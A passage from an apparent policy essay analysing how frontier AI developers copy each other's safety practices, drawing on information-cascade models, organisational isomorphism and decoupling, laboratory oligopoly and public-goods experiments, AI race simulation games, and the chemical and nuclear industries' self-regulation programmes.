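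A follows its own verdict. B can work out A's verdict from A's decision. If B's verdict agrees, B does the same as A, and if it disagrees, the two verdicts cancel out and B tosses the coin. If the test is in fact worth adopting, the possibilities are as follows.

| Private verdicts | Probability | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both favourable | 49% | Both adopt |
| A favourable, B unfavourable | 21% | A adopts, B tosses a coin |
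| A unfavourable, B favourable | 21% | A rejects, B tosses a coin |
| A and B both unfavourable | 9% | Both reject |

If we divide each coin-toss row evenly between its two outcomes, the probability is 59.5 percent that both developers adopt the test, 19.5 percent that both reject it, and 21 percent that one adopts it and the other rejects it.

If A and B have both adopted the test, C knows that A's verdict was favourable and that B's probably was. Even if C's own verdict is unfavourable, there is a 57 percent chance that the test is worthwhile, so C adopts it whatever its verdict. D and E therefore can't infer C's verdict from its decision, so they are in the same position as C and adopt too. Similarly, if A and B have both rejected the test, everyone after them rejects it. If A and B have split, their decisions cancel out, and C and D are in the position that A and B were in.

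Since every split only restarts the process, the chance that a cascade is wrong when it finally begins is 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7 percent. For verdicts that are right with probability p, it is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

A cascade begins within four decisions 96 percent of the time. A single developer relying on its own verdict would be wrong 30 percent of the time. A majority vote of three developers that judged the test independently would be wrong 21.6 percent of the time, and a vote of all five 16.3 percent. So even a very long line of developers that watch each other's decisions does worse than a majority vote of three independent developers.

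### What later adopters add, and how cascades break

An outsider who has seen A and B adopt the test should put the chance that it is worthwhile at 75 percent. That chance stays the same after C, D and E adopt it, because they would have done so whatever their trials had found. If all five had adopted it without seeing each other's decisions, the chance would be 98.6 percent. A government that treats five similar safety frameworks as five independent expert opinions may therefore be far too confident in them. *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* proves more generally that when several predecessors share information, a rational person can in essence imitate only one of them, unless they also deliberately go against some of the others. People who regularly imitate more than one can become confident in a wrong conclusion.

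A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on so little evidence. Suppose all five developers have adopted the test when a public report concludes that it is worthless, and that such reports are right only 60 percent of the time, less often than a developer's own trial. For a developer with an unfavourable verdict, the chance that the test is worthwhile would drop from 57 to 47 percent, and it would now reject the test. The same would be true if two hundred companies had adopted the test before the report came out. Developers with favourable verdicts would still adopt it, so each developer's decision would again depend on its private evidence.

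Each actor in the model decides only once, while real developers revise their policies. If several of them reconsidered a test after the same report, they might drop it together, even if the report was weak. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with conformity that rests on punishment or on a direct benefit from matching others, which becomes more robust as more people conform. The strict-or-loose game is an example of this more robust kind. A small shock can overturn it too, but only if the players' beliefs are close to the tipping point, whereas a cascade always stays close to its tipping point.

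More public evidence usually helps, though its timing matters. Once a cascade has started, new public evidence benefits everyone, because decisions no longer reveal people's private evidence. But Bikhchandani and colleagues construct an example in which a weak public signal before the first decision leaves some people worse off, because it makes the early decisions less informative. A vague early report on a new danger might have this effect if it led the first developers to act without paying much attention to their own trials.

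The first mover also has a great deal of influence in this model. If A's verdicts are right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, B and all later developers defer to A, so every developer is wrong 29 percent of the time. If A is right only 69 percent of the time, B trusts its own verdict more than A's. C can then combine their two verdicts with its own, and is wrong only 22 percent of the time. A slightly better leader therefore makes the developers after B worse at judging the test. This is a concern for AI safety because the company that knows most about a danger is likely to act on it first.

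*Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021) presents a model in which competition makes imitation a better way to learn by exposing firms to a diverse set of industry leaders. Firms in an industry with one permanent leader would copy that leader's faults along with its strengths. The frontier AI market has few firms, but the leader does change, as when Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's.

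As a remedy, Banerjee suggests making some people decide using only their own information. If A, B and C had to judge the test without seeing each other's decisions, C's chance of error would rise from about 26 percent to 30 percent, while D's and E's would fall from about 25 percent to at most 22 percent. The total gain is small with only five developers, but it would be larger if many more companies, or a regulator, relied on what the first few did.

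The model only partly fits frontier AI. It assumes that developers see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them, whereas a company that publishes its test results gives its rivals evidence they can weigh for themselves. In the version of the model where people see each other's evidence, enough contrary findings will eventually change everyone's behaviour. The choice is also seldom a plain yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. A developer that adopts a rival's four-week test but runs it for one week reveals some of its doubts. However, the model also assumes that private verdicts are independent. Safety researchers at the five companies read much of the same work, so even a vote among them would contain less evidence than the calculation suggests.

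### Legitimacy and the three pressures

In a cascade, each developer still wants to know whether the test works. Sociologists have studied copying in which organisations care less about whether a practice works. Isomorphism is their term for the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble each other. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) distinguishes coercive, mimetic and normative forms of it.

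Coercive pressure comes from the organisations a firm depends on, above all the state. A cloud provider would also exert coercive pressure if it demanded a security audit before renting out its chips. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads a firm that can't tell what works to model itself on one that appears successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people who have had the same training and move between the same employers bring the same idea of good practice with them.

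DiMaggio and Powell tied these processes to conditions that are easy to find in frontier AI. One is dependence on centralised resources. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Another is unclear goals and uncertain technology. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. A third is professionalisation. AI safety is a young profession, but members from different companies already act together, as they did in the 2026 petition on slowing development.

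Coercive pressure fits under outside pressure and mimetic pressure under imitation, but normative pressure is harder to place among the four explanations of a correlated move. Safety staff at four developers might all push for the same test because they learned about it at the same conference, without any company copying another or any government or customer demanding it. The conference would have worked much like a common shock, except that its effects might take years to appear. An outsider could easily mistake the resulting policies' shared vocabulary for a sign of imitation.

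Similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of what caused it. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, complains that many researchers treated isomorphism as the reason practices spread, when the original theory treated it as a result. Saying that developers publish similar frameworks "because of isomorphism" explains nothing unless we also identify the pressure that made them similar.

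### Adopting a policy without changing the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that an organisation can gain from adopting a respected practice whether or not the practice works. They called such practices myths, meaning that people take them for granted as the proper way to do things. A large company without a personnel department would look badly run, even if the department would have achieved little. Adopting the accepted practice also helps an organisation avoid claims of negligence, so a developer whose model had contributed to a disaster would rather face a court with a safety framework than without one.

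Unlike the evidence in a cascade, this pressure keeps increasing as a practice spreads, because the companies without it become more conspicuous. The fifth framework adds no evidence that frameworks work, but it can put strong pressure on a sixth company that doesn't have one. A small piece of bad news about their effectiveness should also do less damage than in a cascade, since the companies didn't adopt them for their effectiveness alone.

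Meyer and Rowan predicted that when a respected practice gets in the way of the work, organisations would adopt it on paper but change little about what they do. This is called decoupling. For example, a framework might require a safety committee to approve every release, while the release schedule gives the committee one afternoon to read 400 pages. The committee meets, so the company can truthfully say that it follows its framework, but engineers work to much the same deadlines as before.

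Decoupled organisations tend to avoid inspection because it would expose the gap between their formal policies and their practice. Meyer and Rowan wrote that these organisations rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith", in which people assume that colleagues and partners are doing their jobs properly. This doesn't require anyone to lie. The person who wrote a framework may sincerely believe that the engineers follow it, and the engineers may think their shortcuts are consistent with its spirit.

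Decoupling is most tempting when a policy is easy to publish but expensive to carry out, as many safety commitments are. A few people can write a framework in a few months, but following it could delay a product worth billions. The theory thus gives reason to expect developers' documents to become similar sooner than their conduct does. Only audits of that conduct can show how large the gap is.

A policy adopted only on paper may still matter later, because employees can quote it in arguments with management and journalists can judge the company against it. Meyer and Rowan's theory explains why a firm might adopt a policy without meaning to change much, but the firm may find the policy harder to ignore than it expected.

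### How shared safeguards change the risk of disaster

Correlation between failures changes the risk to society even if each company's own risk stays the same. Suppose five developers each have a safeguard against helping people make biological weapons, with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five developers use an identical safeguard that works everywhere or fails everywhere, both chances are 10 percent. The expected number of failures is 0.5 in both cases.

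Real safeguards would probably fall between these extremes. In the middle column of the next table, the developers share a component that has a 5 percent chance of failing, and if it fails, every safeguard fails. Each safeguard also has parts of its own, which bring its total chance of failure to 10 percent.

| Number of failures | Independent safeguards | One shared component | Identical safeguards |
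|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 7.4% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

Uniformity helps if a single failure is enough for disaster. Someone trying to make a weapon can put the same question to all five models and needs only one of them to answer. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent if their safeguards are independent and 10 percent if they are identical. But uniformity is harmful if society can cope as long as one system still works. A hospital that finds one developer's model unreliable can switch to another's, unless the others are unreliable for the same reason. Even if a disaster takes just two failures, independent safeguards are slightly safer than identical ones.

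Copying may also change how good the safeguards are. If one company's failure is enough to cause a disaster, a shared safeguard reduces the danger as long as it fails less than 41 percent of the time, about four times the failure rate of the safeguards the companies would have built alone. But if a disaster requires all five companies to fail, the shared safeguard must fail less than once in 100,000 times to reduce the danger. It would have to be 10,000 times more reliable than the safeguards it replaced, and copying a rival is very unlikely to achieve that.

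These figures apply to shared failures, but companies can adopt the same policy and still fail independently. Five developers may adopt the same security rule, and then one forgets to revoke a former employee's password while another leaves a server exposed. If copying a poor rule raised each company's chance of such a lapse from 10 to 20 percent and the lapses remained independent, the chance of at least one lapse among the five would rise from 41 to 67 percent. Decoupling makes it more likely that failures are independent, because the companies then share only the policy's text.

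The cascade model combines both effects. Suppose again that a safety test is worth adopting and that each developer's private judgment is right 70 percent of the time. If the five developers decide independently, at least one wrongly rejects the test 83 percent of the time, but all five reject it only 0.24 percent of the time. If they decide in turn and watch each other, at least one rejects it 40.5 percent of the time, and all five reject it 19.5 percent of the time. Watching each other makes the later developers right a little more often, but the chance that no developer runs the test becomes about 80 times as high.

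## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

When five developers adopt the same safety test, an outsider can't tell which of them ignored its own evidence, because that evidence is private. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher provides the evidence and so knows what each participant saw before deciding. Researchers can also change the number of competitors, or what competitors know about each other, while holding everything else constant.

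### Cascades

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether people follow earlier decisions against their own evidence. They picked one of two urns without revealing which. Each participant in turn saw a private draw from it and announced a guess about which urn it was, earning money if correct. Cascades formed in most of the periods in which early guesses leaned far enough to one side to make following them rational.

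How often a cascade goes wrong depends on how informative the draws are. If two thirds of the balls in each urn are that urn's colour, and people follow their own draw when the evidence is evenly balanced, one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn. A person relying only on their own draw would be wrong one time in three.

The experiment supports the cascade model's least obvious assumption, that people will set aside their own evidence because of a stranger's guess. But its participants knew how the guessing worked and what everyone was trying to do, whereas a developer doesn't know how carefully a rival tried out a safety test or whether the rival adopted it to please a customer.

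Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to what others reported. They observed substantial cascades. The conformity version is closer to the position of a head of safety who will escape blame for a mistake that every rival also made. Agreement between such people is even weaker evidence that a test works, because they have a reason to agree even if they all doubt it.

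### Two, three, four or five sellers

Most experiments on market size use a Cournot market, in which each participant runs a firm and decides how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, so the firms earn the most jointly by producing little, but each can gain by producing more. Low output is roughly comparable to long safety testing because both are forms of restraint that benefit firms if they all keep to them.

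Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. There was some collusion between pairs of firms. Groups of three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium output. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced at or above the Nash level. In the cartel formula, the discount factor that firms need to sustain collusion rises gradually, from 0.5 for two firms to 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. In the laboratory, cooperation fell more abruptly, and most of it was gone with three firms.

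*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several studies that found more collusion in markets with fewer firms. In one, by Fonseca and colleagues (2018), firms that couldn't communicate colluded more as their number fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more collusion among two firms than among three, but the difference wasn't significant when the participants were managers.

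More time helps two or three firms collude, but apparently not four. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues had people play for 1,200 periods instead of the usual 50 or so. Groups of two and three competed fiercely for the first 50 periods, then slowly became more collusive. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found the same with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive. Frontier developers have released far fewer than 1,200 generations of models, so the early, competitive periods are probably the better comparison for them.

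The frontier market's HHI is roughly 2,100 to 2,200, whether measured by revenue or computing power, which is equivalent to between four and five firms of equal size. On this evidence, that is too many for cooperation without communication. But developers do communicate, and the heads of two of them discussed a pause on a public stage in January 2026. Restraint may also be easier to sustain in safety testing than in a Cournot market. When a Cournot firm cuts output, the price rises and its rivals' best response is to produce more. If safety tests are strategic complements, a developer's best response to a rival that tests more is to test more too.

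### Copying the most profitable rival

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) kept the number of firms at four and varied what each firm knew. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. The firms' joint profit would be highest at a total output of 49.5. The Nash equilibrium output was 79.2, and at 99 the price would equal the unit cost and firms would earn nothing. Six groups played 40 rounds under each of five conditions.

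| What each firm knew besides its own results | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Market conditions and rivals' combined output | 82.6 |
| Market conditions and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing | 93.6 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and that conditions were constant and the same for all | 96.4 |
| Each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison. Firms in both rows understood the market, but those that could also see each rival's output and profit produced 11 percent more. At the average outputs in these rows, the four firms would together earn about 1,360 without that information and 680 with it. The last row deserves little weight because its players lost money in nearly every round and some may not have understood the game. No group in any condition managed to collude.

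Copying has this effect because all four firms sell at the same price, so whichever produces the most also earns the most, as long as the price is above cost. Suppose each firm produces 19.8 units and earns 392. If one firm raises its output to 24, the price drops. Its own profit falls to 374, but each rival's profit falls to 309, so it now earns more than they do. If the other three copy it, each of the four earns 72.

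A player calculating its best response would have produced less when a rival expanded. Huck and colleagues found that some players did this, while others imitated whoever was doing best. There were enough imitators to make the market more competitive.

Imitation can intensify an AI race for the same reason. A developer that cuts its testing from four weeks to one might lose some sales because customers become warier of every AI product, yet still report the best quarterly results in the industry. Rivals that copy the most successful firm would then cut their testing too. The damage may be harder to notice than in the experiment, where the firms bore the whole loss and saw it in the next round. Much of the harm from a careless release could fall on the public, perhaps years later, and would not appear in a comparison of revenues.

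Imitating the most successful company would also spread restraint if that company were a strict one. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023 and had overtaken OpenAI in revenue by the summer of 2026, so a rival hoping to match its success might copy the framework, or might decide that the success came from Anthropic's coding tools and copy those. Players in the experiment had only one thing to imitate, whereas a developer has to guess which of a rival's many policies increased its revenue.

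*Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000) reports a follow-up experiment in which some firms saw each rival's actions and profits and others saw only averages. Competition was again stronger among firms with the individual figures. This complicates the argument from repeated games that firms can sustain restraint more easily if they can watch each other. That argument assumes firms use what they see to punish rivals that cheat, but participants in the experiment used it to find out who was ahead.

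Frontier developers face an unfavourable balance of information. Estimates of their revenue appear every few months, but outsiders can rarely check how long they tested a model. The 1999 experiment suggests a partial remedy, because firms that knew more about market conditions competed less harshly. The closest equivalent in AI might be better public evidence of how much skipping a test harms a company.

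### Who follows a good example

A developer that adopts a costly practice hoping others will follow is relying on what economists call conditional cooperation, which means contributing more to a shared good when others contribute more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how common it is among 44 students at the University of Zurich. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. Each member would finish with 32 tokens if everyone gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything.

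The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. The researchers picked one member of each group at random and used that person's table to set a real contribution, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The students played the game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the students (22) gave more when others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30 percent, were free riders who wrote zero in every row. Six students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

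So a leader's example would prompt many people to contribute, but usually less than the leader did. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly, and most of the rest gave less. Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that contributions would keep falling if such people played repeatedly. For example, a group might have one free rider and three people who each give 80 percent of the other members' average contribution in the previous round. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they each give 5.3 in the next round, then 2.8, then 1.5.

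If one of the three instead gives all 20 tokens in every round, the other two settle at about 7.3 tokens each and the decline stops. But the leader finishes each round with 13.8 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody had contributed, while the free rider finishes with 33.8. A company in the leader's position would need some other reason to continue, such as concern about the danger or customers who pay for its reputation. If it stopped, the other two would soon reduce their contributions too.

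The six students who gave less once others gave a lot suggest that a stricter leader may not always make others stricter. Free riders are probably the bigger problem in a small industry. If companies behaved like these students, at least one of a leader's four rivals would be a free rider about three times in four. However, the students were anonymous, whereas journalists and customers can name a developer that refuses to join.

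### Games about an AI race

Role-playing exercises come closer to developers' real decisions, but they are much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without seeing one another's choices, and they can keep some moves secret. At the end, a dice roll usually helps decide whether the most advanced AI is safe.

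Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Players included university students and staff of think tanks, insurers and AI companies. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

The company teams generally raced each other, and almost always did so when all research was public. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally, which is a form of decoupling. Players also signed treaties and broke them in secret. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. When companies cooperated, it was usually because a government had nationalised them or drawn them into a partnership. In these games, outside pressure therefore produced more joint restraint than imitation or voluntary agreement did.

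The game sessions are weak evidence of how companies behave. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The three people who reported the patterns helped design the game, ran the sessions and judged the results of players' moves, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. Players came mostly by word of mouth from circles already interested in AI risk. There was also no comparison group, such as sessions with five company teams instead of two.

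Sessions lasted four to five hours on average, and players knew the game would end. A team that broke a treaty on the last turn could not be punished on later turns. Theory predicts betrayal under these conditions, so the defections that Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw in the closing minutes may have resulted more from the known ending than from anything about AI.

A person playing a chief executive also acts out what they think chief executives do. The games are therefore a better guide to how people expect executives to behave than to how executives actually behave. These expectations still matter, because expectations decided the outcome of the strict-or-loose game. If people in the industry expect rivals to praise safety in public and neglect it in private, that belief could make the loose outcome more likely, even if it was wrong at first.

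### From students to companies

The sums at stake in the laboratory were small. Players in the 1999 market experiment earned an average of 25 German marks (about $14.50), but would have earned 43 marks by playing at the Nash level throughout. A student can ignore a loss of that size, but a chief executive who lost two fifths of the company's profit by copying a rival would have to explain it to investors. The investors might stop the copying, or they could equally compare the company's growth with its rivals' and demand more copying. Waichman and colleagues found a weaker result among managers, which is one reason not to assume that professionals will respond to the number of competitors as students do.

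A company's decisions also depend on several people, who may differ in their willingness to cooperate. Its chief executive may be a conditional cooperator while its largest shareholder is a free rider, and its head of safety may have been hired to satisfy a regulator. The Zurich percentages describe individuals, and there is no obvious way to use them to estimate what percentage of boards would cooperate.

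The market experiments also included no one whom the firms might harm. When the players competed harder, they reduced only their own profits, and in a real market their customers would have paid less. Developers that cut their testing may endanger strangers, and some of their employees would resign or go to the press to prevent it, which nobody in a Cournot experiment had a reason to do.

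## Evidence from other industries

Companies in other industries have faced choices more like a frontier developer's than those in any laboratory game, with large sums at stake and the risk that a mistake could kill people living nearby. Researchers can't set these companies' payoffs or see their private evidence, but they can often compare hundreds of firms.

### Following rivals abroad

In *Oligopolistic Reaction and Multinational Enterprise* (1973), Frederic Knickerbocker found that American manufacturers in the same industry tended to open plants abroad in the same country at around the same time. He thought they did this to limit their risk. When two rival tyre makers both build factories in Brazil, both gain if Brazil turns out to be a cheap place to make tyres and both lose if it doesn't, so neither gets far ahead of the other.

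A common shock, such as a boom in the Brazilian car market, could have produced the same clusters. To tell the two causes apart, Knickerbocker compared industries with different HHI scores, reasoning that firms with few rivals would be more likely to react to them. Clustering increased with concentration, except in the tightest oligopolies, where it was lower than in looser ones. Knickerbocker attributed this drop to collusion, since firms that already cooperate have less need to match each other's moves. But collusion could also increase clustering. A cartel member that found much cheaper production abroad would be tempted to undercut the others, which would give the others more reason to follow it there.

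*Oligopolistic Reaction and Foreign Direct Investment* (Yu and Ito, 1988) compared the American tyre industry, which has few firms, with the more competitive textile industry. Tyre makers' foreign investments depended partly on what their rivals did, while textile firms did not actively respond to competitors. However, the two industries differ in many ways besides concentration. *Revisiting Oligopolistic Reaction* (Head, Mayer and Ries, 2002) reports that research on Japanese investment in the United States has had mixed results. Kogut and Chang found a positive effect of industry concentration, but Hennart and Park found no significant effect of rivals' earlier investments.

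Head and colleagues tested the logic of Knickerbocker's argument with a mathematical model in which each firm decides whether to move its plant to a country where production costs are uncertain. In most versions of the model, a firm has less reason to move once its rivals have moved, because it would face more competition there. Only a strong dislike of risk reverses this. A firm that stays at home while its rivals leave will be at a disadvantage if foreign costs turn out to be low, and a very cautious firm will accept a lower expected profit to avoid that risk.

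In the simulations, following became the better choice only at a high coefficient of relative risk aversion, about 17. Someone with that coefficient would give up roughly 6 percent of their income to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 percent. Many economists consider values above 10 implausible, though it takes about 18 to explain why shares have historically earned so much more than government bills. At still higher values, a four-firm market has two stable outcomes, with all the firms at home or all of them abroad, much like the strict-or-loose game.

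The model predicts more following in concentrated industries, but this depends on the measure of caution. In the worked example, replacing four firms with nine quadruples the caution needed for following in absolute terms. It also cuts each firm's profit to a quarter, so the caution needed is unchanged relative to profit. The model also does not reproduce the drop in following that Knickerbocker found in the tightest oligopolies.

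Copying a rival's safety practices should be easier than copying its decision to build a factory, because a second factory in Brazil takes customers from the first and a second safety test doesn't. A developer that is unsure whether a month of testing is worthwhile can match a rival that does it, knowing that if the month is wasted, both will have wasted it. The same caution could also lead it to match a rival that cuts its testing to a week.

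### How governance practices spread between firms

*Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) traced how two practices spread among large American companies during a wave of hostile takeovers. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply once an unwelcome bidder has acquired a certain stake, which makes the takeover far more expensive. A golden parachute promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover. Companies adopted both in response to the same threat, but pills spread quickly and parachutes slowly.

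Poison pills spread between companies that shared a director, while golden parachutes spread among companies with headquarters near each other. In research published in 1991, Davis had found that sharing directors with at least two companies that already had a pill made a company one and a half to two and a half times as likely to adopt one itself. Davis and Greve explained the difference between pills and parachutes by how legitimate each practice seemed to directors. A board could present a pill as a defence of the shareholders, while a parachute looked more like a favour to management.

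The Delaware Supreme Court also encouraged the spread of poison pills by upholding their use in November 1985, which let lawyers at hundreds of companies recommend them with more confidence. The ruling's timing fits the wave of adoptions, but it doesn't explain why companies with ties to earlier adopters were more likely to adopt pills. Those ties aren't conclusive evidence of imitation either, since companies that share a director may also share a law firm or a bank.

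Safety and governance practices are unlikely to spread between frontier developers through shared directors, because American antitrust law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of competing companies. Shared directors also no longer predict which large American companies adopt a new practice, as boards have become less connected. The contrast between poison pills and golden parachutes applies better to frontier developers. A shared danger may prompt many companies to look for a response, but how fast a particular response spreads also depends on who hears about it and whether they would be embarrassed to adopt it.

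Organisations that adopt a practice with the same name may not be doing the same thing. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, used surveys and records from over 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of errors and delays. Early adopters fitted the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the standard version and gained legitimacy from it. For example, an early adopter might have used the methods to shorten the wait for blood tests, while a later one might have set up the recommended committees because modern hospitals were expected to have them.

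Meyer and Rowan's theory of respected practices would predict this, though hospitals that waited may have had less to gain. Late adoption can still change behaviour. When American companies began to require that directors win a majority of shareholders' votes, the early adopters were companies that were already responsive to their shareholders. Late adopters had been no more responsive than other firms, but they became more responsive after adopting the rule. A late adopter's reasons for adopting a practice therefore don't reliably predict whether its behaviour will change.

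### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made its code, Responsible Care, compulsory for its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

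The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. One code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how large a reduction. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the trade association a report signed by the chief executive. No outside party had to check these reports, and the association had not expelled any company for breaking the codes.

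King and Lenox tested whether members of the Responsible Care program reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

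Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than similar firms. Many of them had presumably belonged to the association before the programme existed, so their higher pollution doesn't show that polluters joined to deflect criticism. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving.

After 1990, members' emissions relative to similar plants improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, but that estimate depended only on the few firms that joined or left during those years. Their comparison of emissions before and after the programme began is more informative. The yearly reduction in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. This difference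 was significant by both methods, although they had only three years of data from before the programme.

Responsible Care may have done more to improve companies outside it, by drawing campaigners' and customers' attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully from the start, or already made the easiest reductions. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a trade association that published only its members' totals could have presented the programme as a success.

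In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join the programme. If Dow Chemical came under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining would cost it little extra, because it would have to make some of the improvements anyway. If Dow joined, its plant in Louisiana would also become a member, for reasons unrelated to conditions there. The study used such differences in the circumstances of a firm's other plants, along with several other predictors of membership, to compare members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members.

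The study covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, equivalent to nearly four years of the 4 percent annual decline across the whole sample. The estimate would be biased if companies moved cleaner technology between their plants, for example if Dow moved it from New Jersey to Louisiana, but that bias would make the programme look better than it was. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, found no average change in pollution relative to plant size, and increases of 7 to 9 percent in only some of the calculations. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

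The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, found that membership made companies in the same industry less likely to have serious accidents. A possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Advice from other members is enough to change a company's behaviour if it already wants to avoid the outcome. By the same reasoning, a shared code might help AI developers stop thieves from copying their models, but do less to prevent harms to other people.

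The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made outside audits compulsory in 2005. Nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them, according to the council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), which also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell whether the programme helped. In early comparisons, members' emissions fell no faster, relative to those of other chemical plants, after the audits became compulsory than before.

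### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, because meeting the regulations was not enough. Industry leaders had reached a similar view that spring, and later told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that they had wrongly equated safety with compliance. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory organisation, which is a body that an industry runs or funds to set and police rules for its members.

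INPO's inspectors include experienced operators on loan from other utilities. In 1991, when Congress's audit office, the GAO, published *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, they evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards stricter than the law's. INPO also analysed faults at individual plants and warned the others about them. It had no legal authority, so it relied on pressure from other utilities. It gives plants numerical grades, and chief executives learn how theirs compare at a private conference with their peers, whose businesses could be ruined by the worst plant.

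In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Rees judged this system of self-regulation surprisingly successful. The title describes the utilities' situation after the accident, when another meltdown anywhere in the country could have led the public to demand the closure of every plant. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise attributes the utilities' support for INPO to their recognition that each one's actions affect them all.

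Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners also have to contribute when an accident at someone else's reactor causes damage beyond that reactor's insurance. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, calls this a suicide pact and argues that it prompted the industry to found INPO. The law can't have been the main reason, since in 1979 an owner's contribution was limited to $5 million per reactor, which was small compared with the loss of a plant. Insurance probably did more to keep utilities in INPO. INPO's grades affect premiums, and Devanney notes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

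INPO was backed by a regulator, the NRC, that could close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. INPO normally kept its reports confidential. GAO found that NRC inspectors stationed at the plants had to read them, but could not take them away or use them as the basis for regulatory action. This arrangement gave utilities less reason to hide problems from INPO, but still made those problems hard to hide from the government.

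American reactors have improved greatly since the 1980s. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures from James Ellis, then head of INPO. In the 1980s, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced 63 percent of its maximum output. By the time Ellis spoke, the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns and produced about 91 percent.

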